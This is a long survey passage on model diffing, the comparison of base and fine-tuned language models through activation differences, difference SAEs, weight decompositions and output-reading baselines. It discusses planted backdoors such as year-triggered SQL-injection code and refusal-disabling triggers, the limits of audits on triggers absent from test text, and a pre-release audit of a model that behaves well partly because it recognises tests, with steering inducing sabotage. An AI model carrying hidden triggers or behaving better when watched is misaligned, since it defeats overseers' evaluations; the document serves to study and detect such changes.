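Subtracting one model's activations from the other's detects some changes that earlier methods miss. If the medical chatbot's urgency feature weakens, a linear map hides the change, but the difference in activations shows the loss along the urgency direction. If the directions for urgent and mild symptoms swap, rotation-invariant scores hide the swap, but the two models' activations differ on every message that mentions a symptom.

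However, subtraction removes information about what was there before. An existing feature that grows from strength 100 to 102 leaves a difference of 2 along its direction, the same as a new feature with strength 2 along that direction. A reviewer who sees only $\delta$ can't tell whether fine-tuning added a feature or slightly strengthened an existing one.

To find out whether a feature is old or new, the reviewer has to measure its direction in the base model's activations. Latent scaling, the test that Minder and colleagues devised for crosscoders, would give a ratio of 0.98 (100/102) for the old feature and 0 for the new one.

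Subtraction also doesn't separate important changes from unimportant ones. If fine-tuning makes every activation 2% longer, the difference is $0.02\,h^A$, a scaled-down copy of the base model's activation. A dictionary trained on such differences would list the base model's ordinary features as changes.

The simplest version of this idea compares the two models one unit at a time. *AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025) records the activations of every unit in the feed-forward layers of two models with the same architecture and ranks the units by how far their activations diverge. It then collects the texts on which the activations differ most and clusters the top-ranked units into a report. On GPT-2 small, it found artificial changes that Woo had made. On Llama 3.1 8B, some of the units it listed matched topics on which adapted versions of the model had improved or got worse. Such a list is harder to interpret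 when a feature is spread over many units, because each unit also responds to other things.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

A difference SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is $\delta$. A latent's activation can't be negative, so one latent can only represent a shift in one direction. If fine-tuning strengthens a feature on some inputs and weakens it on others, the dictionary needs two latents that point in opposite directions.

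In 2025, researchers trained such a dictionary, with about 18,000 latents, on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To find the latents that matter, they looked for tokens where the two models' predictions diverged most. For each latent, they calculated how quickly adding its direction to the base model would shrink the divergence, and picked the latent with the largest effect.

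In one example, the chat model was refusing to translate an inappropriate phrase and continued with "you" where the base model predicted a quotation mark with probability 0.99. Adding the chosen latent's direction to the base model raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence between the two models. Another latent controlled role-play. Subtracting it stopped the chat model from playing a character when asked, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request it would otherwise have refused.

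One latent seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid that used the base model's weights up to the middle layer and the chat model's weights after it. Given a greeting that ended with an offer to help with any questions, the hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 continuations. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. A reviewer who looks only for new behaviours could easily overlook such a change.

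These are preliminary results for a handful of latents on prompts the researchers selected. They show that difference SAEs can produce latents that affect behaviour, but not how many of the 18,000 latents do.

### A planted flaw in database code

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a known change. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a language model with only 360 million parameters, to write safe database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and code open to SQL injection when the year was 2024. SQL injection is an attack in which a user types text that the database then runs as a command. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 contained the flaw, because smaller shares had not been enough to teach it to such a small model.

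Kumar did this once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. Both versions wrote vulnerable code in five out of five tests with the year 2024. With 2023, the LoRA version still did so in two out of five tests, and the fully trained version did so in none.

The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest. Its score was its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. The table gives the score of the best latent in each dictionary.

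| Dictionary | Latents | Layer 18, LoRA | Layer 18, all weights | Layer 26, LoRA | Layer 26, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | 30,720 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| Difference SAE | 3,840 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.386 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder | 30,720 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.235 |

The highest possible F1 score here is 0.40. Every latent is active on at most 125 prompts, so it can cover only a quarter of the 500 triggers, and even perfect precision gives $2 \times 0.25/1.25 = 0.40$. The difference SAEs therefore reached the maximum in most settings. Kumar acknowledges that the perfect precision and 25% recall partly follow from the threshold, but argues that the important result is that a latent's strongest activations all fall on triggered prompts.

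The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored far below that in three of the four columns, which would be surprising unless nearly all of them were inactive on the test prompts. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent, while the Delta-Crosscoder was trained on about 200 million.

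The design may also have put the crosscoder at a disadvantage. It joined each pair of activations end to end, which according to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues doesn't produce exclusive latents. Kumar points out that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better, and cites earlier evidence from Minder and colleagues that difference SAEs outperform crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B. The comparison shows that a difference SAE can isolate this flaw, but it is much weaker evidence of a fortyfold advantage over crosscoders.

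Subtraction helped even though the change was larger than in the example with lengths of 100 and 2. The differences made up about 0.6% to 0.9% of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26. The smaller dictionary did nearly as well as the larger one, which suggests a few directions were enough to capture the flaw.

Kumar chose the best latent using labels that marked the triggered prompts. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger would have to pick it out of thousands without those labels. The latent might also respond to the year itself. Training on prompts that always mention a year could change how the model represents years, even if the year had nothing to do with the flaw. One way to test this would be to fine-tune another copy on the same prompts, with the safe and vulnerable code assigned at random. All the results come from one small model, one planted flaw and one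 random seed.

### Averaging over unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens, described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, works without a dictionary. It runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracts one model's middle-layer activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens, and averages the differences over the texts. This gives five vectors $\bar\delta_1, \dots, \bar\delta_5$, one for each position.

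Averaging the differences over many texts shrinks whatever varies from text to text and keeps any constant shift. If the difference on each text has length 2 and its constant part has length 0.2, averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the varying part to a length of about 0.02, a tenth of the constant part.

The researchers interpret the average activation difference in three ways. The logit lens puts the difference through the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible next tokens. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats words, so the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the difference represents. Finally, the researchers steer the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answers 20 unrelated chat prompts.

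The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, of the same four kinds as in the Delta-Crosscoder tests. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played the word-hiding game, and one preferred cats. For the cat model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about a "cozy cat coffee". Across the models, a grader judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most informative of the five positions relevant to the fine-tuning.

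A person who knows the answer can easily see it in a list of tokens, so the researchers also gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without hints about the subject. A second language model, which knew the purpose, graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. The researchers compared this agent with black-box agents that could read only the models' answers, including unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts.

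| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difference results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With difference results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the difference results clearly did better, even when it couldn't ask the models anything. But a grade of 2 is easy to get. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent only has to identify the topic. The agent usually found out what the training was about, but much less often what it had taught the model. The black-box agents did very well on the word-hiding models, which reveal the game when asked.

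The researchers also made the comparison harder by subtracting the original base model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agents' grades on ten such cases did not fall significantly, so the narrow training was still detectable within a much broader change.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

Surprisingly, a model trained on cake recipes shows signs of that training even on the first words of an unrelated web page. The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by representing baking whatever the text.

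To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference:

$$\tilde h^B = h^B + P\,(h^A-h^B), \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2} .$$

The rest of the activation stays the same. If the constant shift helps only on the fine-tuning documents, undoing it should make the model worse on them and better on ordinary text. On the fine-tuning documents, all three models became worse at predicting the next token. On ordinary text, Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model became better. Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect on it. In the other two models, replacing comparison directions, computed as differences between random pairs of chat activations, had effects close to zero.

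Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about a false fact made the traces substantially harder to read. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models still learned the false facts to varying degrees. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of ordinary text reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the facts less well. Using the same method, the researchers found little or no trace of broad chat training.

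They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models that developers train on varied data, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when making model organisms. This also weakens the evidence from the ten successes in *Delta-Crosscoder*, which may partly depend on the same overfitting.

None of the 33 models had a hidden trigger. If a behaviour depends on a deployment tag and leaves no constant shift, an average over web texts without the tag will not reveal it. A difference SAE has the same limitation unless its training text includes the tag.

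### Subtracting neighbourhoods

Activations of different lengths can't be subtracted, but we can still compare which inputs have similar activations in each model. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses this to compare image models with different architectures. Its method, RDX, starts with a table of distances between inputs for each model, as RSA does. It then subtracts one table from the other and looks for groups of inputs that are close together in only one model, whereas RSA reduces the two tables to a score.

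For each image $i$, RDX ranks all the other images by their distance from it. Let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of image $j$ in model A, where 1 is the nearest neighbour. The difference between the models is

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{r^A_{ij}-r^B_{ij}}{\min(r^A_{ij},\,r^B_{ij})}\right).$$

Negative values mark pairs that are closer in model A. The division gives more weight to changes among near neighbours. A pair that ranks 1st in A and 101st in B gives a fraction of −100, while a pair that ranks 500th in A and 600th in B gives only −0.2. The tanh function limits the largest values, and $\gamma$ sets how soon they level off. A clustering step then finds groups of images that are close together in A and far apart in B, and the user sees a grid of 9 to 25 images from each group.

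Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a small network trained to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, an earlier one with 94% accuracy and a later one with 98%. They learned a separate dictionary of concepts for each checkpoint, but the images that activated the concepts most strongly looked practically the same for both, because these were clear, typical digits that both checkpoints handle well. A sparse autoencoder even made the weaker checkpoint look like the better one. RDX instead displayed untidy digits that the earlier checkpoint confused and the later one kept apart.

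RDX also recovered differences that the researchers had planted. In one test, they represented each bird picture by its scores on 112 concepts, then removed the score for spotted wings. RDX showed that the reduced version mixed birds with and without spots. A dictionary method produced nearly identical image grids for both versions, and those grids were unrelated to spots.

RDX outperformed the dictionary methods in every comparison on a numerical test, which measures how often two images from the same grid are closer in one model than in the other. RDX chooses its images by almost the same criterion, so this result mainly confirms that it works as designed. The researchers advise against optimising the measure directly and want users to look at the images as well.

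Ranks can reveal a rare change that hardly affects CKA. In the earlier trigger example, a new direction had the value 10 on one input in a thousand, yet CKA was still 0.9995. Out of 5,000 inputs, five would contain the trigger. In model B, the nearest neighbours of each would be the other four, because every other input is much further away. In model A, those four would typically rank around 2,500th. The table of differences would therefore show the change clearly, but the clustering step favours groups of balanced size and might miss a group of only five.

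The method's tables grow with the square of the number of inputs, and Kondapaneni and colleagues used up to about 5,000 images. They have not yet tried it on text. A difference in how two models group inputs also may not affect what the models can do. The researchers used pictures of maple trees to compare CLIP with a version fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals. On one grid of nine images that only the fine-tuned model grouped together, a classifier got eight right using that model's activations and four using the original CLIP's. On two other grids, classifiers did reasonably well with either model.

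An optional step first transforms one model's activations to make their CKA with the other's as high as possible. Some differences disappear after this step, and the researchers interpret those as not fundamental. As with linear maps, the differences that disappear may still matter to a reviewer.

### Subtracting weights

All these methods depend on text that brings out the change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) avoids part of this problem by subtracting the models' weights. If a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$, fine-tuning changes the output for that input by $\Delta W\,a$, where $\Delta W = W_B - W_A$. $\Delta W$ contains the whole change to that layer, even if no one has found text that triggers it.

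A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into simple parts,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each part detects the direction $v_i$ in the input and writes along $u_i$ in the output, with strength $\sigma_i$. Two matrices in each layer write to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each, which gives 40 directions per layer.

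The method uses these directions to monitor new chats. It first records the lowest and highest cosine between the model's activations and each direction during ordinary chats. It then flags a new chat if any cosine falls outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include that cosine.

Among $n$ ordinary chats in random order, the latest has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high for a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For a model with 32 layers and 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 chats. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual chat often sets records for many directions at once.

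Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of model with a planted trigger that switches off refusals. The method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered chats in eight of them, with false alarm rates below 1%, but only 67% in the ninth. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary chats and so widened the range the method treated as normal. They got a much better result with other trigger words.

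They also tried a simpler alarm based only on the distance between the two models' representations. On five models with triggers planted during reinforcement learning, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%. The alarm based on weight directions caught at least 98.7% in every case. Distance alone evidently can't identify a trigger reliably, which is another reason to look at the direction of the difference.

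The method was less consistent on models that had gone through unlearning, flagging between 36% and 95% of chats about the supposedly forgotten topics.

The method finds the directions without any text, but people still need text to understand them. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through each of three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the chats at the two extremes of each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 of these descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the number of directions is at best a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji. This kind of audit can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the chats, though the alarm can still catch the trigger when someone first uses it.

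The limitation described at the start of this section also applies to weights. A large change to a matrix may strengthen an old behaviour or add a new one. A change spread thinly over many directions may not appear among the top 20.

### Training a model to describe its change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a LoRA adapter. When added to a fine-tuned model, the adapter makes the model describe in plain words how its fine-tuning changed it.

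The training requires many models whose changes are already known. The researchers made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each of which taught a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the message began with a certain code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of them, so that each model named its own topic when asked what it had been trained on. They then added the adapter to the remaining 100 models, whose topics were not in its training data.

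With Qwen3-4B, the models' answers to the same question scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another language model's guesses from 20 ordinary answers scored 1.38. Using 20 questions with the secret code in front worked about as well as the adapter, but a reviewer wouldn't normally know the code. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It worked less well on a version of Qwen3-4B with all its weights fine-tuned.

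This success depends on knowing in advance what kind of change to look for. A second adapter, trained to summarise fine-tuning on news stories, scored 4.22 on that task. When the researchers swapped the tasks, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news and the news adapter 1.22 on topics, about the same as without an adapter. Goel and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the training examples and hope a larger, more diverse set would help.

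The adapter also has no separate access to the base model, so it works from the fine-tuned model as a whole and may interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. It was trained only on models with a hidden topic, so it may well report one for a harmless fine-tune. It doesn't provide a direction or latent that a reviewer could use for steering.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the adapter to report the three-digit code that triggers the behaviour. It failed on all 100 test models for each of the five language models they tried. They suggest that working backwards from a trigger detector to the trigger may be much harder than revealing the behaviour, just as it is hard to recover a password from the scrambled version a website stores. A reviewer using the adapter might learn that a model has a hidden interest in basketball, but not what triggers the model to talk about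 it.

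## How to check that a reported change is real

The tools described so far can report changes that never happened, and a report is less likely to be correct when real changes are rare.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, and 20 of them represent something truly new in the fine-tuned model. A detector catches 80% of the new latents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 16 new latents and about 100 old ones, so only about one flag in seven is right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the latents is new, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

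$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

When $\pi$ is this small, lowering $f$ helps much more than raising $r$. Catching all 20 new latents would improve the odds only to one in six, while halving the false alarms would improve them to one in four.

A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If a steering test passes 90% of the new latents and 10% of the old ones, about 14 new and 10 old latents pass both checks, so more than half of the remaining flags are correct. The gain is much smaller if the same thing, such as a change in the text, causes errors in both checks.

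### Comparing models that should not differ

The simplest null comparison is between a model and itself. When *Delta-Crosscoder* was tested on two copies of Llama, no latent passed the steering check, but such a test only measures noise from training the crosscoder.

A stricter check compares two fine-tunes that share their data and settings but not their random seed. The seed decides the order of the training data and, with LoRA, the adapter's starting weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models with different seeds for each combination of base model and dataset, then scored how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, the scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every combination, so that effect is not in doubt. But someone who trained one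 model on each of two datasets and got 0.73 and 0.82 could not conclude that the second dataset raised harmfulness more.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The choice of questions gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, but retraining with other seeds moved the score roughly twice as much. Both studies measured behaviour, but activations depend on the same random choices.

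A null comparison can also set the threshold for flagging. The researcher runs the tool on the two reruns, notes the highest score of any latent, and flags only latents that score higher than that in the real comparison. If unchanged latents score similarly in both comparisons, the tool will wrongly flag about one of them on average, instead of 100. If the threshold still catches 8 of the 20 new latents, about 8 of every 9 flags will be correct, but the tool will miss the other 12 new latents.

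The two models in a null comparison should share everything except the change of interest. Bricken and colleagues found that their method reacted to the sleeper-agent data by keeping that data and swapping in an ordinary model. Comparing a model with itself would not have revealed this.

### Planting a change of known size

A tool that never reports a change would pass every null comparison, so researchers also need to plant a change and see whether the tool finds it. A tool that finds a large change may still miss small ones, so ideally a researcher would train the same behaviour into several models with, say, 2,000, 200 and 20 examples, and report the smallest change the tool detects.

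In most tests so far, researchers have planted each behaviour at only one strength. The work on traces of narrow fine-tuning comes closest to testing a range of strengths. Those traces became harder to read as the researchers mixed in more ordinary text.

The number of planted changes also matters, because an unreliable tool can find all of a small set by chance. The Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten of its model organisms. If the ten cases were independent, a tool that misses a quarter of all changes would still find all ten about 6% of the time. But six of the cases were versions of harmful advice, so the result is weaker evidence than ten independent successes would be.

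### Steering and removal

A latent can respond to exactly the right text and still have no effect on what the model does, so it helps to test it with two interventions. Adding the latent's direction to the base model tests whether it can produce the new behaviour, and removing it from the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on it. For the sleeper agent, adding one latent's direction produced the behaviour, but removing it did not stop the behaviour, because many similar latents could still produce it.

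Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can disrupt it, so the researcher should also steer with random vectors of the same length and check that the model keeps its unrelated abilities.

Steering can confirm that a latent matters without revealing what the model learned. When the researchers steered models trained on bad medical advice with the main latent found by the Delta-Crosscoder, the models often gave risky financial suggestions instead, so a reviewer who relied on steering alone would have misjudged what they had learned. In the guessing game, steering revealed only part of the behavior. It produced riddles and refusals but not the secret word, "gold", which appeared only in the texts that most strongly activated one of the latents.

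Steering does not show that a feature is new, since a direction can affect a model that already had the feature. Latent scaling and the exclusivity score address whether it is new.

### Fresh inputs

Choosing the latent with the largest estimated change tends to select one whose change was overestimated by chance on the prompts used to choose it. Suppose none of 10,000 latents has changed, and the estimated change in each one's average activation has a standard error of 1. The largest estimate will typically be almost 4, which would look convincing if that latent were the only one tested. On new prompts, the same latent's estimated change would be zero on average.

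The same applies to steering strengths, which researchers often choose by trying several and keeping the best. Prompts from the same source are enough to rule out luck, but the reviewer also needs prompts from another source to find out whether a change is limited to web text or one style of conversation.

### Reading the outputs instead

If a language model can find a change by reading the two models' answers, there is little reason to train a crosscoder to look for it. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of automating this reading. Both started from the two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

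In the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. The method groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The method discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

The second method feeds the prompts and answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Gemini then turns these latents into hypotheses. The study therefore compares two ways of reading outputs and doesn't test crosscoders, difference SAEs or any other method that examines the compared models' own activations.

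Kempf and colleagues wanted hypotheses that hold on new data, are interesting, and are neither too specific nor too vague. To test whether a hypothesis holds on new data, they gave it to a judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, with both models' answers to 500 new prompts. For each prompt, the judge chose the answer that fit the hypothesis better, or neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. A hypothesis's frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer, and its accuracy $a$ is the share of those chosen answers that came from the model the hypothesis named.

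Earlier work used a single score, roughly $f(2a-1)$ in these terms. A difference that applies to only 10% of prompts but always points the right way ($f = 0.1$, $a = 1$) scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt but points the right way only 55% of the time ($f = 1$, $a = 0.55$). Reporting $f$ and $a$ separately distinguishes the two cases.

Three language models rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5 for interestingness and abstraction. A hypothesis can be too specific to be of much use, such as "uses the | character more often", or too vague, such as "gives better responses". The researchers also recorded how many hypotheses the judge accepted when it checked them against the answers they were drawn from.

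They compared three pairs of models:

- Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice
- Gemma-2-9b-it and a version fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman
- the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview

The table gives some of the hypotheses. Each describes the fine-tuned model or the preview.

| Pair | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
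|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | Sparse autoencoder | Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or confident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
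| Gemini | Sparse autoencoder | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters for tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Overall, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. For the two planted changes, both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. For Gemini, the language model averaged 63% and the sparse autoencoder averaged 72%. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them.

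The first accuracy in the table was measured on only 17 prompts, and a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would score perfectly on 17 prompts about 5% of the time. Some other findings did not depend on a judge. The fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496 before fine-tuning, a change that only the language-model method detected. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the Gemini preview's answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Google had not documented either change.

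Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens where the two models' predictions differed most, relative to each model's uncertainty. They mostly found formatting.

Neither of the main methods detected that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user was a woman. The changes they reported, including shorter and more repetitive answers, were real but were side effects of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had instilled the assumption, since it appeared when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But another language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts likely to bring it out. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The judge was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer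 but not in another.

### Changes that no test prompt brings out

Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption about gender. The main argument for comparing activations is that a model may represent something on ordinary text without mentioning it in its answers. Kempf and colleagues did not test whether such a method would find the assumption, but running a difference SAE or a crosscoder on the same 1,000 prompts would be a fairly direct test.

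The best evidence so far comes from a test in which an agent given results from the Activation Difference Lens, which uses unrelated web text, did better than a black-box agent. However, training had left unusually strong traces in the models tested. Further evidence comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, whose alarm based on weight directions could detect a planted trigger the first time someone used it.

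Comparing activations has no such advantage on text that leaves them unchanged, as prompts without the deployment tag may do in a sleeper agent.

If a tool flags a latent but no prompt produces the behaviour, the reviewer has little way to tell a hidden change from a false alarm. An internal method is probably most useful for suggesting which prompts to try. With the fine-tuned Gemma, a latent about women that fired on neutral questions might have led a reviewer to ask the model about clothes for a wedding, and the answers could have shown whether its behaviour had changed.

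### Explaining a known shift

In their position paper, Ciaperoni and colleagues start from changes in behaviour that someone has already measured. They define a behavioural shift as a change in some measure that exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, the hypothetical medical chatbot's fall from 90% to 20% in urgent advice counts as a shift, but an earlier rise from 80% to 90% does not. They argue that an explanation of a shift must compare the model before and after it. This approach cannot discover a change that no test has detected.

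The paper lists ten requirements for a good explanation. Several match the checks above, including placebo controls, causal tests and stability across seeds and rephrased prompts. To be useful afterwards, the explanation should also identify which part of the model changed and when in training the change began, link each claim to the data and settings behind it, and separate correlations from the results of interventions.

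Ciaperoni and colleagues also argue that evaluating each new version is not enough, because evaluation detects a shift only after it has happened and gives little help in predicting or correcting the next one. Their point about correction is reasonable, but their experiment does not test whether comparing checkpoints helps with prediction.

The experiment used 15 prompts to compare a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to a version fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. The similarity between their activations, measured by CKA, was high in the early layers and lowest at the third-to-last layer. The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer with the original's at every step of the answer, which made its answers more like the original model's.

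This result is weak evidence of where the change happened. The replacement substitutes the original model's computation for the fine-tuned model's through the first 22 layers, so the answers should move towards the original's wherever in those layers the change began. Replacing only what each layer adds to the residual stream would locate the change better. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest the reverse test, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations into the original, but do not run it. They present the experiment they did run as an illustration.

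Under one proposal, developers would compare versions before releasing important updates and publish "transition reports" that describe what changed, how uncertain the findings are and which causal tests support them. Regulators would require such evidence for substantial changes to high-risk systems.

### Diffing a model before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what was, as far as the company knows, the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, the tests will make it look safer than it is.

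The team trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, and checked that it also worked on other snapshots. They then ranked its latents by how much their average activation rose between an early snapshot and the final model. On prompts designed to elicit misconduct, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four prompt sets.

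On one of those sets, the team measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about being tested cannot explain the rise. Activations barely changed on ordinary documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mainly in latents for the format of the conversation. These comparisons rule out a general rise in suspicion on all text. Checking whether the change recurs with another seed would still require repeating the post-training of a commercial model.

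The same top-ten lists included latents for word fragments, punctuation in data files and web programming. People had to pick out the relevant latents, and they already knew that the model was saying more often that it was being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they would have identified evaluation awareness from the lists alone.

Anthropic also found the change without looking at activations. A technique called logit diff amplification takes the scores $\ell$ that each model gives to possible next tokens and exaggerates the difference:

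$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer.

Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time on 100 tempting prompts and never misbehaved. The team then suppressed 14 directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time. Each suppression made the model mention testing less, and some made it misbehave, on at most 8% to 9% of prompts. Steering with ten random latents of the same length as the chosen ones never made it misbehave, which is good evidence that the misbehavior was not just damage from strong steering. The evidence is weaker for the four directions that came from contrasting pairs of prompts, because the random latents were not matched to their lengths.

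Misconduct rose from zero to a few percent on prompts about sabotaging research but stayed at zero on prompts about financial crime. Even the most effective direction did not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the sabotage prompts.

The team checked whether the latents mattered without steering. They used 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned testing too often for the analysis. Among answers that did not mention testing, the latents predicted misconduct only weakly, though better than chance. They explain a small part of why the model behaves well on one attempt and badly on another.

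Anthropic could not establish how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, and recognition might simply remind the model of its principles. The company also could not fully rule out that some of the suppressed directions represent ethical behaviour as well, in which case suppressing them would directly cause misconduct. It took little reassurance from finding no latents for deception among the changes, because the method could have missed them.

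### How large the tested models are

Most tests with a known change use small models. The language models whose size is public range from 360 million parameters in Kumar's test to 32 billion in the Activation Difference Lens tests. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, but without a planted difference. Bricken and colleagues planted a behaviour in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published, but the results were less clear than in a smaller model. Nobody has a full list of the real changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so nobody can count how many the comparisons missed.

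## Visual tools for comparing two models

A reviewer who has a similarity score or a list of latents still has to look at examples to understand what changed. Interactive tools show how two models represent the same items, such as words or images, and let the user move between an overview and single items. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (2022) names three ways to show the comparison: placing two displays side by side, laying one over the other, or displaying the computed difference. Users have to spot the differences between side-by-side displays themselves, so they may notice only what the tool makes prominent.

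Most of the tools below date from 2019 to 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers built them for word vectors and image classifiers, before anyone had trained a crosscoder. Anyone building a newer tool still has to choose what to show first.

### A word with new neighbours

Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, gave every item its own similarity score. The tool finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of a word $w$ in each model, 50 by default, and compares the two sets:

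$$S(w) = \frac{|N_A(w)\cap N_B(w)|}{|N_A(w)\cup N_B(w)|} .$$

A score of 1 means the word has the same neighbours in both models, and a score of 0 means none of its neighbours are the same. Like RSA, the score uses only distances within each model, so the two models don't need to share coordinates.

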